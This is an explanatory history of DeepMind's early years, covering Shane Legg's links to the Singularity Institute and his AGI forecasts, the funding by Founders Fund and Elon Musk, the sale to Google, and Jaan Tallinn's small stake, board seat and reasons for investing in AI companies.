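# Jaan Tallinn's investment in DeepMind and Demis Hassabis's early ties to the AI-risk community

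## Shane Legg and the Singularity Institute before DeepMind, 2000 to 2011

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and as Google DeepMind it is now one of the leading developers of AI. Its founders wanted from the start to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can do. But some of their first money and contacts came through people who feared that AGI might soon lead to superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intellect across a wide range of fields, and that superintelligence might destroy humanity. Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, backed the company early, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, later took a stake and a seat on the board.

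Both men belonged to, or gave money to, the AI-risk community, a loose network of researchers, writers and donors who treat advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Legg's own ties to that community predated DeepMind and came through the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit.

### An institute that changed its mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and a few supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The "singularity" is the point at which machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. At first Yudkowsky wanted to reach that point as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would work out what was right and do it.

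He gave up that assumption in stages. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, already treated it as an open question whether a machine mind would turn out helpful or hostile, and described the goals and architecture that a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need. In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates the sharper break to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. After that, the institute held that a superintelligence would probably be lethal unless its builders worked out its goals very carefully before they built it.

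Thiel, who had made his first fortune as a co-founder of PayPal, began to fund the institute in 2005, after its focus had shifted to the dangers of AI. In 2006 he, the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. DeepMind's founders reached him around the time of the 2010 summit.

### From Intelligenesis to the Gatsby Unit

Legg is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics. After his master's degree he spent two and a half years as a database programmer. He said in Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg* that this taught him that a regular job in a regular office was "totally and absolutely not for me". He then wrote software, mostly for American AI companies, including Intelligenesis, the start-up of the mathematician Ben Goertzel, who hoped to build a general thinking machine. Yudkowsky gave a talk there in 2000, when the Singularity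 Institute was new and still wanted to speed up the arrival of advanced AI.

Legg and Goertzel also spread the term "artificial general intelligence", which they arrived at in conversation when Goertzel needed a label for a book about general-purpose thinking machines. Neither knew that Mike Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security, according to Frontier Voices, an online archive of statements by AI leaders. Accounts of Legg's career often credit him with coining it.

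In 2003 Legg went back to university, to a research institute near Lugano in Switzerland, for a doctorate under Marcus Hutter. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect learning agent. AIXI considers every computable way its surroundings might work, gives the simpler possibilities more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, since it needs infinite computing power. But it gives theorists something definite to prove theorems about, and Legg used it to define intelligence itself. His measure can be written

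Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments. An agent scores well if it succeeds in a great many of them, with the simple ones counting for most. A high score implies nothing at all about whether the agent's goals are good ones.

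Legg (2008) devoted the last few pages of his finished thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, to whether building superintelligent machines is a good idea. He considered three routes (scaling down theories like AIXI, simulating the brain, and artificial evolution) and concluded only that it was not obvious all of them would fail. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that "power amplifies intention". Since the consequences would be immense, he argued, even a small probability of success was reason to prepare. He wanted this to start early because ethical thinking has usually trailed behind technology by decades or more, and waiting until intelligent machines looked very likely would leave too little time.

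In the same pages Legg called the Singularity Institute "perhaps the premier organisation" working for the safe development of powerful AI. He listed the speakers at its 2007 conference, including Thiel, as a sign that serious people had begun to pay attention. But he also noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal.

The sympathy between Legg and the institute was mutual. After his doctorate, Legg won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, according to a speaker's biography published ahead of a lecture (Wood, 2009, *Machine super intelligence*). The sum was small, but it came from the institute's circle two years before DeepMind existed.

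Legg then received a Swiss research grant, and later took a post at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London, where he studied how brains learn from reward. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had turned to neuroscience, was also a researcher there. The two bonded after a lecture Legg gave in 2009.

On 31 October 2009, Legg gave a public talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College. David Wood, a London technologist who chaired the talk, described it in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) and singled out the last of Legg's 43 slides as the one to remember. In it, Legg supposed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaflop (10^15 calculations a second), researchers would have powerful learning algorithms of the "deep belief network" kind, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain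 learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and some would show promising results and get time on the largest supercomputers, which would be a thousand times faster again. There would be no practical theory of Friendly AI. Legg called this the Halloween Scenario, and a few months later he was helping to set up DeepMind, one of the groups working on brain-like AGI.

When Despres asked Legg what he would love to accomplish before he died, Legg said he wanted to invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world a much better place. He also hoped to make a significant contribution to AI safety, but thought the problem so tricky that he was "not expecting much".

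### The 2011 interview

Legg gave the fullest statement of his views on risk in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old and little known. He was replying to a contributor to LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started, who was emailing the same questions to a range of AI experts.

Assuming no global catastrophe, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. When he considered the risk of human extinction from badly made AI, he distinguished extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction within a million years of it. He thought humans would probably go extinct at some point, with technology playing a part. For extinction within a year, he offered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Later writers have often quoted the upper figure by itself. The range is too wide to be a useful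 estimate, but it is hardly reassuring. He thought prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, because he expected a machine that decided to get rid of us to do so efficiently.

Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought awareness of the problem was too low, but he saw a danger in raising it, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. He thought more money would help only a little, and could even make things worse, because the obstacle was cultural. He expected the study of AI's risks to remain fringe until people believed that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes.

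Legg was less sure than Yudkowsky about a sudden takeoff. He expected that once a human-level system existed, the people who understood it would scale it up before it began to improve itself. He said "we just don't know" whether the process would then go very fast or stall because each gain in intelligence required ever more computing power.

In an end-of-year blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) put the single most likely year for roughly human-level AGI at 2025 and the average of his distribution at 2028, with 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, a researcher in the AI-risk community, objected in the comments that so narrow a window required some explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed, and named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as one who did. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. At the end of 2011 Legg left the forecast unchanged and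 described it as a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell with its long tail on the late side. If such a curve starts in 2011, peaks at 2025 and averages 2028, its midpoint is about 2027 and a tenth of the probability falls after about 2036. In the interview, he put the last tenth after 2050. The middle of his forecast was therefore steady, but the late end depended a good deal on how he was asked.

### Which comes first, the theory or the machine?

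Legg and the institute plainly disagreed on whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to solve AGI. When the interviewer asked him about this, Legg called it a chicken-and-egg problem. He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level AI would work, and asked how anyone could then make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth pursuing, but that an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

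Legg had been more pointed in a 2009 blog post. He wrote that, to an outsider, the institute seemed committed to a single, centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design, and he predicted that betting on one such project would almost certainly fail. He proposed something closer to a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams, drop the ones that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, everyone would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

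Yudkowsky answered that this is too late. Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making organisation, recorded a conversation about strategy in which he said he had never had much hope of going to an AGI project on the verge of disaster with a set of results that would make its AI safe. The builders would need to have worked with the right level of concern "from the ground up". If a powerful system is made of parts that nobody chose with safety in mind, there may be no technique that can make it Friendly. A reader of Legg's interview made a milder version of the point, saying that one can study a whole class of possible designs, establish that the class is safe, and only then explore inside it. That would break the circle, provided somebody can find such a class.

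Goertzel was also on Legg's side. Although he was an adviser to the institute, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) he rejected its central claim that AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI might be an existential risk, but said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear logical argument for the stronger claim. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala and a co-author summarized the institute's plan as developing the perfect theory and then building a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. A practical objection was that the institute's lead in the theory of friendliness, where it had almost no competition, was no reason to expect it to build AGI first.

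Later events have favored Legg's side in the first half of this dispute. The AI systems that matter now are very large neural networks that learn from data, and their makers only partly understand how they work. Nobody in 2008 could have written a safety proof for them, and the institute never came close to building an AGI. Legg preferred safety work on actual systems, and by 2017 he was in charge of that work at DeepMind. According to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, it had recently included a "big red button" for switching off machines that misbehave.

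The second half looks worse for him. His venture-capital scheme works only if the parent organisation controls every team that might succeed, because otherwise a leading team that stops to make its design safe loses its lead. Legg had no such organisation. He co-founded one team, others followed, and the race he had warned of in 2011 made it much harder to arrange a pause at the critical moment. He had written in his thesis that waiting for clear signs of success would leave too little time. In September 2026 Legg told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and that a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, to slow the release of the most advanced models was "worth considering" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). In the 2009 scheme, everyone turns to safety at roughly this stage, but by 2026 competitors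 had to negotiate that step with one another.

### The forecast since

Legg has hardly changed his date, but he has changed how he describes what he expects by then. In December 2025 he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He now defines minimal AGI as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, could do everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. His 2009 estimate of 2028 was an average, and it was for "roughly human level AGI". He gave even odds in 2011 and began using the word "minimal" later. Frontier Voices conflates these statements when it reports that in 2009 he gave even odds on minimal AGI by 2028.

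Legg's shorter-range predictions were a little early. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^18 calculations a second by about 2020. Frontier, in Tennessee, was the first on the standard ranking to do so, in 2022. At the end of 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, sound, movement and language. Nobody had combined those by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and steer a robot arm, came in 2022 and fits most of the description. He had once considered 2025 the most likely year for AGI, but in September 2026 he told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had arrived.

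Hassabis still measures progress against Legg's old forecasts. In an April 2026 interview, which Versolexis transcribed, he recalled that the founders had predicted AGI about 20 years from their start in 2010, and judged the field "pretty much on track". (Legg's published estimates were slightly shorter, at 15 to 18 years.) Hassabis then saw a very good chance of AGI within five years. By October he had cut that to two or three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. This is close to what Legg calls full AGI, which Legg expects in the early 2030s, later than Hassabis does.

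## How Founders Fund came to back DeepMind, 2010 to 2014

In 2010 Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had a plan for building AGI but no investors. Hassabis already knew that London had little venture capital to offer. In the late 1990s, when he was raising money for his first company, the games studio Elixir, a man who described himself as a venture capitalist took him to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, told this story at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. California had more venture capital, but AI was out of fashion there too, and DeepMind's first product was more than a decade away. Thiel was a better prospect than most because he was rich, liked strange projects and already gave money to the Singularity Institute.

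### The summit and the chessboard

Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August. Hassabis argued that the builders of AGI should use the brain's methods without copying its wiring cell by cell. Legg talked about measuring machine intelligence.

But Hassabis had come to meet Thiel. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the New York Times (Metz, Weise et al., 2023, *Ego, fear and money*). He had found out that Thiel loved chess, and Hassabis had once been the second-best player in the world under 14.

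Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's biography in the newsletter Millicosm. Metz and colleagues also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. Legg's years on the edge of the institute had therefore given Hassabis a connection to Thiel, one of the few people likely to fund him.

Accounts differ slightly on where Hassabis and Thiel first spoke. In the newspaper version, Hassabis went to a cocktail party at Thiel's town house, saw a chessboard in the living room and knew he was in luck. In Mallaby's version, they met at the conference, where Hassabis didn't mention his company but remarked that chess is all about the balance between the bishop and the knight. (The two pieces are worth about the same but move so differently that much of the game's skill lies in knowing which to keep.)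 This interested Thiel, who invited him to the house the next day, and Hassabis made his real pitch there. The two versions otherwise fit together if the party was part of the summit weekend and the pitch came after it. Both probably come from Hassabis, who gave interviews to the reporters and to Mallaby many years later.

### When the money came, and what it bought

Metz and colleagues write that Thiel and his firm "soon" agreed to invest, and that the founders were at work by the autumn of 2010. Official records suggest a slower sequence. *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, from Companies House, the British register of companies, dates the incorporation to 23 September 2010, more than five weeks after the summit, so Thiel heard the pitch before the company legally existed. The company was called Friars 2022 Limited until 15 November, according to CompTrack's *DEEPMIND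 TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, a copy of the register's data. That sounds like a shelf company, which a law firm registers in advance and sells ready-made, so the founders may not have taken it over until later in the autumn.

Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that the company issued shares on 22 December 2010 and 25 February 2011. That April, it reported the appointment as a director of Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner who handled the investment. The list does not name the buyers of the shares, but *Timeline of DeepMind*, a secondary compilation, dates the Founders Fund investment to February 2011, alongside money from Horizons Ventures, the Hong Kong firm of the billionaire Li Ka-shing. The February share issue and Nosek's appointment both fit that date. Most likely Thiel agreed in the second half of 2010 and the money arrived early in 2011.

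Metz and colleagues put the sum at £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. Mallaby rounds it to $2 million and has said more than once that it bought half the company. That share is hard to reconcile with the shareholdings at the time of the sale to Google, which Business Insider took from DeepMind's annual return in a story that Pulse republished as *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. The percentages and dollar values below are based on those share counts and a sale price of $650 million, and exclude any options the founders held.

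| Holder | Shares | Stake | Value at $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20 million |
| All shares | 16,406,358 | 100% | $650 million |

The three founders together held almost 31%, so the story's headline is true only if each founder is counted separately. If the fund and the founders had each owned half after the first round, later share issues would have diluted both holdings in the same proportion. The fund bought more shares later, so it should have ended up with more than the founders, but it ended up with less. Perhaps the founders received extra shares along the way, or the 50% went to all the first-round investors together. Either way, the 50% figure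 is better attributed to Mallaby than stated as settled.

A DeepMind spokesperson told Business Insider that "the founders always held a board majority", but that is doubtful for 2011. The filings for that year list Hassabis, Nosek and David Gammon as directors and Suleyman only as company secretary, so the founders had a majority only if Gammon is counted on their side. The company reported Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn as directors in January 2012, and from then on the founders had three seats to the investors' two.

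### What the investors wanted

The people who describe the deal attribute it to Thiel's taste for unpopular bets. Although he was a donor to the institute, none of them says he invested in DeepMind to make AGI safer. He was comfortable with the company in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have invested in it, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography. He ran his firm on the same principle. Most venture partnerships vote on their investments, but Thiel thought that voting would fill the portfolio with middling companies that nobody objected to, when nearly all the profit in venture capital comes from a few improbable successes. So he let a partner with a strong conviction go ahead with an investment.

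Thiel also liked Hassabis. He told Mallaby that people tend to have one company inside them, and that for Hassabis it was the one that would build AGI. An investor can value that single-mindedness without caring whether AGI is dangerous. Thiel is known to have pressed the founders on only one point, a move to Silicon Valley, and his reasons were commercial. Hassabis recalled in 2017 that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and perhaps not outside the West Coast, and that he thought Silicon Valley's power was "sort of mythical". The founders persuaded him otherwise and stayed in London.

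Thiel's later views also suggest that worry about AI was not why he invested, though they are weak evidence about 2010 because he could have changed his mind since. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that in a closed-door lecture in September 2025 he described the Antichrist of the 21st century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. He had certainly heard the case for worrying about AI, and had funded some of the people who made it. That explains how he came to meet Hassabis, but he seems to have invested in DeepMind for the same unconventional reasons he invested in other companies.

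Nosek mattered more to DeepMind day to day than Thiel did. He had worked with Thiel at PayPal, joined Founders Fund as one of its first partners, and pushed the firm to keep increasing its investment in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. By 2010 he was looking for the next Musk. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in June 2026 that Thiel kept the deal at arm's length while Nosek "has got both his arms around Demis". The other partners were reluctant to back a company in London, so Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings, even though Thiel doubted that sitting on boards was a good use of a partner's time.

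Mallaby describes Nosek as falling in love with a founder and an idea, and mentions no worry about extinction. Nosek may well have had such worries, since he spent years around people who did, but his recorded conduct can be explained without them, because he had backed SpaceX in the same headlong way.

### Musk's lunch

Founders Fund also connected DeepMind with Musk, who became its most famous shareholder. About two years after the party, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by the fund and got a tour of SpaceX's headquarters. Over lunch in the cafeteria, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars so that humanity would survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists there. Musk had not considered this and was silent for a while.

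According to Metz and colleagues, Musk soon invested to be closer to the creation of the technology, breaking an informal rule against putting money into companies he did not run. Mallaby tells the same anecdote but sees Musk as an industrialist with a will to win, who heard that somebody else had a more important project and wanted it. The two motives are compatible. Still, of the early backers, Musk is the one whose decision the evidence ties most directly to fear of AI, because a conversation about machines pursuing humanity to another planet won him over. His 3% stake gave him little control over DeepMind.

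By then, people around the company joked about the danger of AI. In 2017, Thiel told Maureen Dowd of Vanity Fair about an unidentified DeepMind investor who kept his shares but said, as he left a meeting, that he ought to shoot Hassabis on the spot because it was the last chance to save the human race.

### Why the money ran short

DeepMind was not rich, even with Thiel and Musk among its shareholders. Its first round was tiny for what it proposed to do, and when it sought larger sums, Nosek's partners asked what the product would be, as venture capitalists ordinarily do. Hassabis found this exasperating. He told Mallaby that AGI would transform or replace every existing product, so anyone who asked which one DeepMind would sell had not understood what AGI meant. He may be right, but that argument gave the partners no way to judge whether the company was worth its price or when they would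 get any money back.

The quarrel came to a head in the Series C, the third main round. Nosek had repeatedly told Hassabis that Founders Fund would lead the round. Mallaby told Ferriss that the fund declined at the last minute and put in a smaller amount as a follower. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and supplies a large part of the money. Losing one late is awkward, especially when it is the shareholder who knows the company best. The LessWrong *Book review* gives a stronger version, in which Thiel had abandoned further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby's version, in which the fund stopped leading but kept contributing, is more precise and should be preferred.

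There was reason to think AI too mainstream in 2012, though the reviewer finds the idea bizarre. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students published a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than researchers had expected. They then auctioned themselves to technology companies. Google, Microsoft and Baidu drove the price up, and Google won with a bid of $44 million for three people with no product, about 20 times Founders Fund's first investment in DeepMind. DeepMind also bid but quickly dropped out. By Thiel's standards, AI was no longer a secret, but an investor motivated by safety would have had more reason to stay once the work began to succeed and the large technology companies got involved.

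The investors who did care about safety could not fill the gap. In a reply to the claim that *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn wrote that he bought shares in the later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Musk had about three times as much. Meanwhile, the auction had shown what Google would pay for the kind of researchers DeepMind employed.

### The sale

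Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. After the Hinton auction, he concluded that he had to sell. He also disliked spending time on fundraising that he could have spent on science.

Google and Facebook were both interested in buying DeepMind by the end of 2012, according to Metz and colleagues. Larry Page, who ran Google, had seen a demonstration of DeepMind's program that taught itself to play old Atari games. He may also have heard about the company from Musk, who had boasted to him about investing in it. Musk later tried to prevent the sale, though his boast may have helped bring it about.

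Facebook offered the founders more money than Google. Hassabis went to dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house, partly to put pressure on Google, and tested his interest in AI. Zuckerberg was thrilled about AI, but he was just as thrilled when Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, so Hassabis decided that he did not grasp how much more AI mattered. According to Metz and colleagues, the bid failed because Zuckerberg would not accept the founders' conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee their AGI. Both reasons may have counted. The conditions are better evidence of concern for safety, since the founders gave up money for them.

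Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014, saying he would safeguard it for humanity. Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power, while Google had plenty. It was also uncertain whether Musk could raise enough money without Thiel's support.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and did not publish the price. The Information (2014) reported more than $500 million. Business Insider later gave $600 million, Metz and colleagues give $650 million, and Mallaby gives £400 million, which he converts to $658 million. The last two are close enough to be the same figure, and "a reported $650 million" is the safest wording.

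Many people in London still think the founders sold too cheaply. Mallaby disagrees, because Google spent almost a billion dollars a year on DeepMind's research over the following decade. The early years cost much less than that average. In 2015 DeepMind lost £54.3 million, mostly on staff, but that one-year loss was still nearly 40 times Founders Fund's initial investment of £1.4 million.

The LessWrong reviewer objects that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent AI company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But they raised it in a different market from the one Hassabis faced in 2013, when he had an Atari-playing program, no revenue and a lead investor who had just backed out. By the time OpenAI began in late 2015, in part because Musk was angry at losing DeepMind, investors could see what Google had paid for such a company. OpenAI also took $1 billion from Microsoft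 in 2019, and Anthropic has taken billions from Amazon and Google.

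## Tallinn's stake, his board seat and his reasons

Unlike Thiel, Jaan Tallinn bought shares in AI companies because he was afraid of AI. His DeepMind stake was tiny, but he sat on the board. Profiles often get the date of his investment wrong. He has explained his reasons often enough that readers can check them against what happened.

### From the essays to the first cheque

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who studied physics, ran a games company and then wrote much of the software behind Skype. eBay bought Skype in 2005, Tallinn sold his shares, and by 2007 he was looking for something to do. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he then came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky wrote it in the 1990s, when he still wanted to speed up the singularity, and predicted that human civilisation would end within thirty years,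 when superintelligence arrived.

Yudkowsky had by then published more than 1,000 articles and posts, many of them on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn found them hard to follow in that form, so he wrote a program to collect them and sort them by date. He told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that the program also marked which of Yudkowsky's cryptic links were worth clicking and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Reading the result took Tallinn most of a year.

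Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky to say he agreed that preparing for AI smarter than people was one of humanity's top tasks. They met in March 2009 at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, beside San Francisco airport, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) describes Tallinn as a sceptic until that meeting, but his email suggests that he had already accepted the main point. The essays had probably convinced him of the danger. He says that the meeting left him "sold" on having to do something about it.

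Tallinn was concerned about AI before he invested in DeepMind. His first gift to the institute came about eighteen months before DeepMind legally existed, and he thinks he has known Hassabis since about 2011. Kahn (2020) reversed this order in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, a profile for Fortune, writing that Tallinn's experience as an early investor in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns". Kahn also called him an early backer of OpenAI. According to Semafor, he offered to pay for safety research there but in the end put no money in.

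### About 1%, bought in the later rounds

Tallinn wrote that his investment fund bought its DeepMind shares in the Series B and Series C, and that he took no part in the Series A, though profiles often call him a Series A investor. He said this in the online reply in which he put his stake at about 1%. The person he was correcting then changed their sentence.

The round in which Tallinn invested matters because a company's first funding helps determine whether it exists. DeepMind had probably been running on Founders Fund's money for ten months when he invested.

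The official filings fit his account. Companies House records an issue of new shares on 28 December 2011, five days after he became a director. The filing list does not label the rounds, but this was most likely the Series B. It also records an issue on 2 December 2013, less than eight weeks before the sale to Google. Between those two dates, the total face value of the company's shares rose from £906 to £1,551. If every share had the same face value, an investor who bought 1.7% of the company in the first issue and nothing afterwards would have had about 1% by the second. Tallinn may therefore have started with a larger stake than he finished with.

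At the reported price of $650 million, 1% of DeepMind was worth about $6.5 million. Tallinn's profit was that amount minus what his fund paid for the shares, which is not public.

Tallinn's DeepMind shares brought in $6.5 million in 2014, a lot of money by the standards of AI safety at the time. Popular Science also lists gifts of more than $310,000 to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and close to $200,000 to start a research centre at Cambridge. Together with his gifts to Yudkowsky's institute, these gifts came to about $1.1 million by 2018, roughly a sixth of the proceeds from his shares.

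### Two years on the board

Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists Tallinn as a director from 23 December 2011 to 24 January 2014. Legg and Suleyman joined the board on the same day as Tallinn, and David Gammon left.

Investors with 1% of a company do not usually get a board seat, and Musk, who had more shares, never became a director. Tallinn may have sat for the Series B investors as a group. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography written for a Singapore conference on AI, calls him a former "investor director", which normally means a director whom investors choose to represent them. The founders may also simply have liked having him there. Either way, it is correct to call him a former investor in DeepMind and a former director of it, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge does.

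While three of the five directors were founders, Tallinn's vote could decide a question only if the founders disagreed. On 11 June 2013, Bart Swanson, an American executive, became the sixth director. The founders then held half the seats, so DeepMind's later statement that they always had a majority is wrong for the company's last seven months of independence. If the founders voted together, they now needed one more vote to win, and Tallinn was the obvious person to provide it. It is unknown whether he ever had to, because British companies do not file board minutes.

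Tallinn was a director when the founders set their safety conditions for a sale. He would surely have approved of the conditions, but accounts of the negotiations credit them to the founders. During the same period he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so he was paying academics to study the danger of AI while helping to oversee a company that was trying to build it. All six directors resigned on the day Google's people took over, which ended Tallinn's formal say in DeepMind.

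### Displacing money that doesn't care

Tallinn defended these investments most fully in the second half of a 2021 podcast interview, *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*. The podcast belongs to the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit he co-founded that works on existential risk. He described two kinds of investment and gave a different defence of each.

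The small investments gave Tallinn access to AI companies. He joked that he invested so that he could "hang around in their kitchens" and talk about the dangers of AI, and added that he had literally done this. People who built AI trusted him as an engineer and investor, and people who feared it trusted him as a donor, so he could introduce the two groups. He often found the researchers more worried than their bosses, and frequently much smarter. He thought this approach had worked pretty well.

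Tallinn justified his larger investments with the displacement argument. He says that if he kept his money, somebody else would fund the company, so his decision affects only who owns it. In his view, people who ask why he funds something he fears wrongly assume that the company would go without the money.

Tallinn argues that it matters who the owners are because most venture capitalists invest other people's money, from sources like pension funds and endowments. They have a legal duty to seek the highest return, and their backers can sue them if they put humanity's interests first. An angel investor invests his own money and is free to lose it. In Tallinn's example, if a company's founders decided that a particular military contract was a bad idea, he could let the profit go, whereas a venture capitalist might have to object.

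This argument is about protecting careful founders from greedy shareholders, which does nothing to guard against careless founders. Tallinn said he trusted founders more than venture capitalists because many of the founders he met were worried about what they were making. That was a fair description of DeepMind, where Legg was openly worried and the founders wanted to refuse military work.

Tallinn was still giving the same reasons three years later. In the May 2024 Manifold episode *Jaan Tallinn*, he said his strategy was to have a voice in the companies and to displace other investors. He was asked whether he went to the offices of Anthropic, by then his best-known investment, and told its chief executive to stop. He said he didn't try, because it wouldn't work.

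### Would the money have come anyway?

A new investor displaces another only if investors offer a company more money than it wants to raise. If the company wants $20 million and investors offer $40 million, a new investor takes somebody else's place. If they offer only $15 million, the new investor's money adds to the total and the company can hire more people. Tallinn considers displacement harmless, but extra money speeds up the work he fears.

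DeepMind from 2011 to 2013 looks more like the second case. Few investors wanted to fund AGI research, and even Founders Fund backed out of leading the Series C, so some of Tallinn's money was probably additional. But the amount was small, and DeepMind had much richer backers. It is hard to believe that the company would have closed without an investor who ended up with 1%.

However, a small stake displaces very little of other investors' money. Founders Fund, the type of venture capital firm Tallinn worries about, still owned more than a quarter of DeepMind at the end. That was enough to block a special resolution, the shareholder vote that British law requires to change a company's constitution. Tallinn's one per cent was too small to block any vote. An investor who is pushed out of one AI company also still has his money, and may well put it into a competitor.

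The board seat raises a further difficulty, because British law requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. Directors may consider the wider consequences of their decisions, but the duty resembles the one that Tallinn says constrains venture capitalists. He was free to give up his own profit as a shareholder, but as a director he had to consider the other shareholders' profits.

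Tallinn's reputation may have been more valuable to DeepMind than his money, since a venture capitalist could have replaced only the money. In 2026, he told Manifold that leaders who admit the existential risk recruit more easily, because talented researchers know that AI could get out of hand and do not respect a boss who denies it. He cited the billions that Mark Zuckerberg had to spend on hiring researchers after his company had dismissed the risk. If Tallinn is right, a well-known safety donor on the board probably also helps a company to recruit, and perhaps to reassure other investors.

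That isn't necessarily bad, since researchers worried about AI risk may do more good inside a leading company than outside it, and these were the people Tallinn hoped to meet in the kitchens. But it means that an investor like him can speed a company up even when his money only replaces what other investors would have put in.

### Leading Anthropic's first round

Tallinn's investments were usually small. Semafor reports that he put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, which suggests about $1 million each. He made an exception for Anthropic, leading its $124 million Series A in 2021. He had met Dario Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute, and contacted him as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company.

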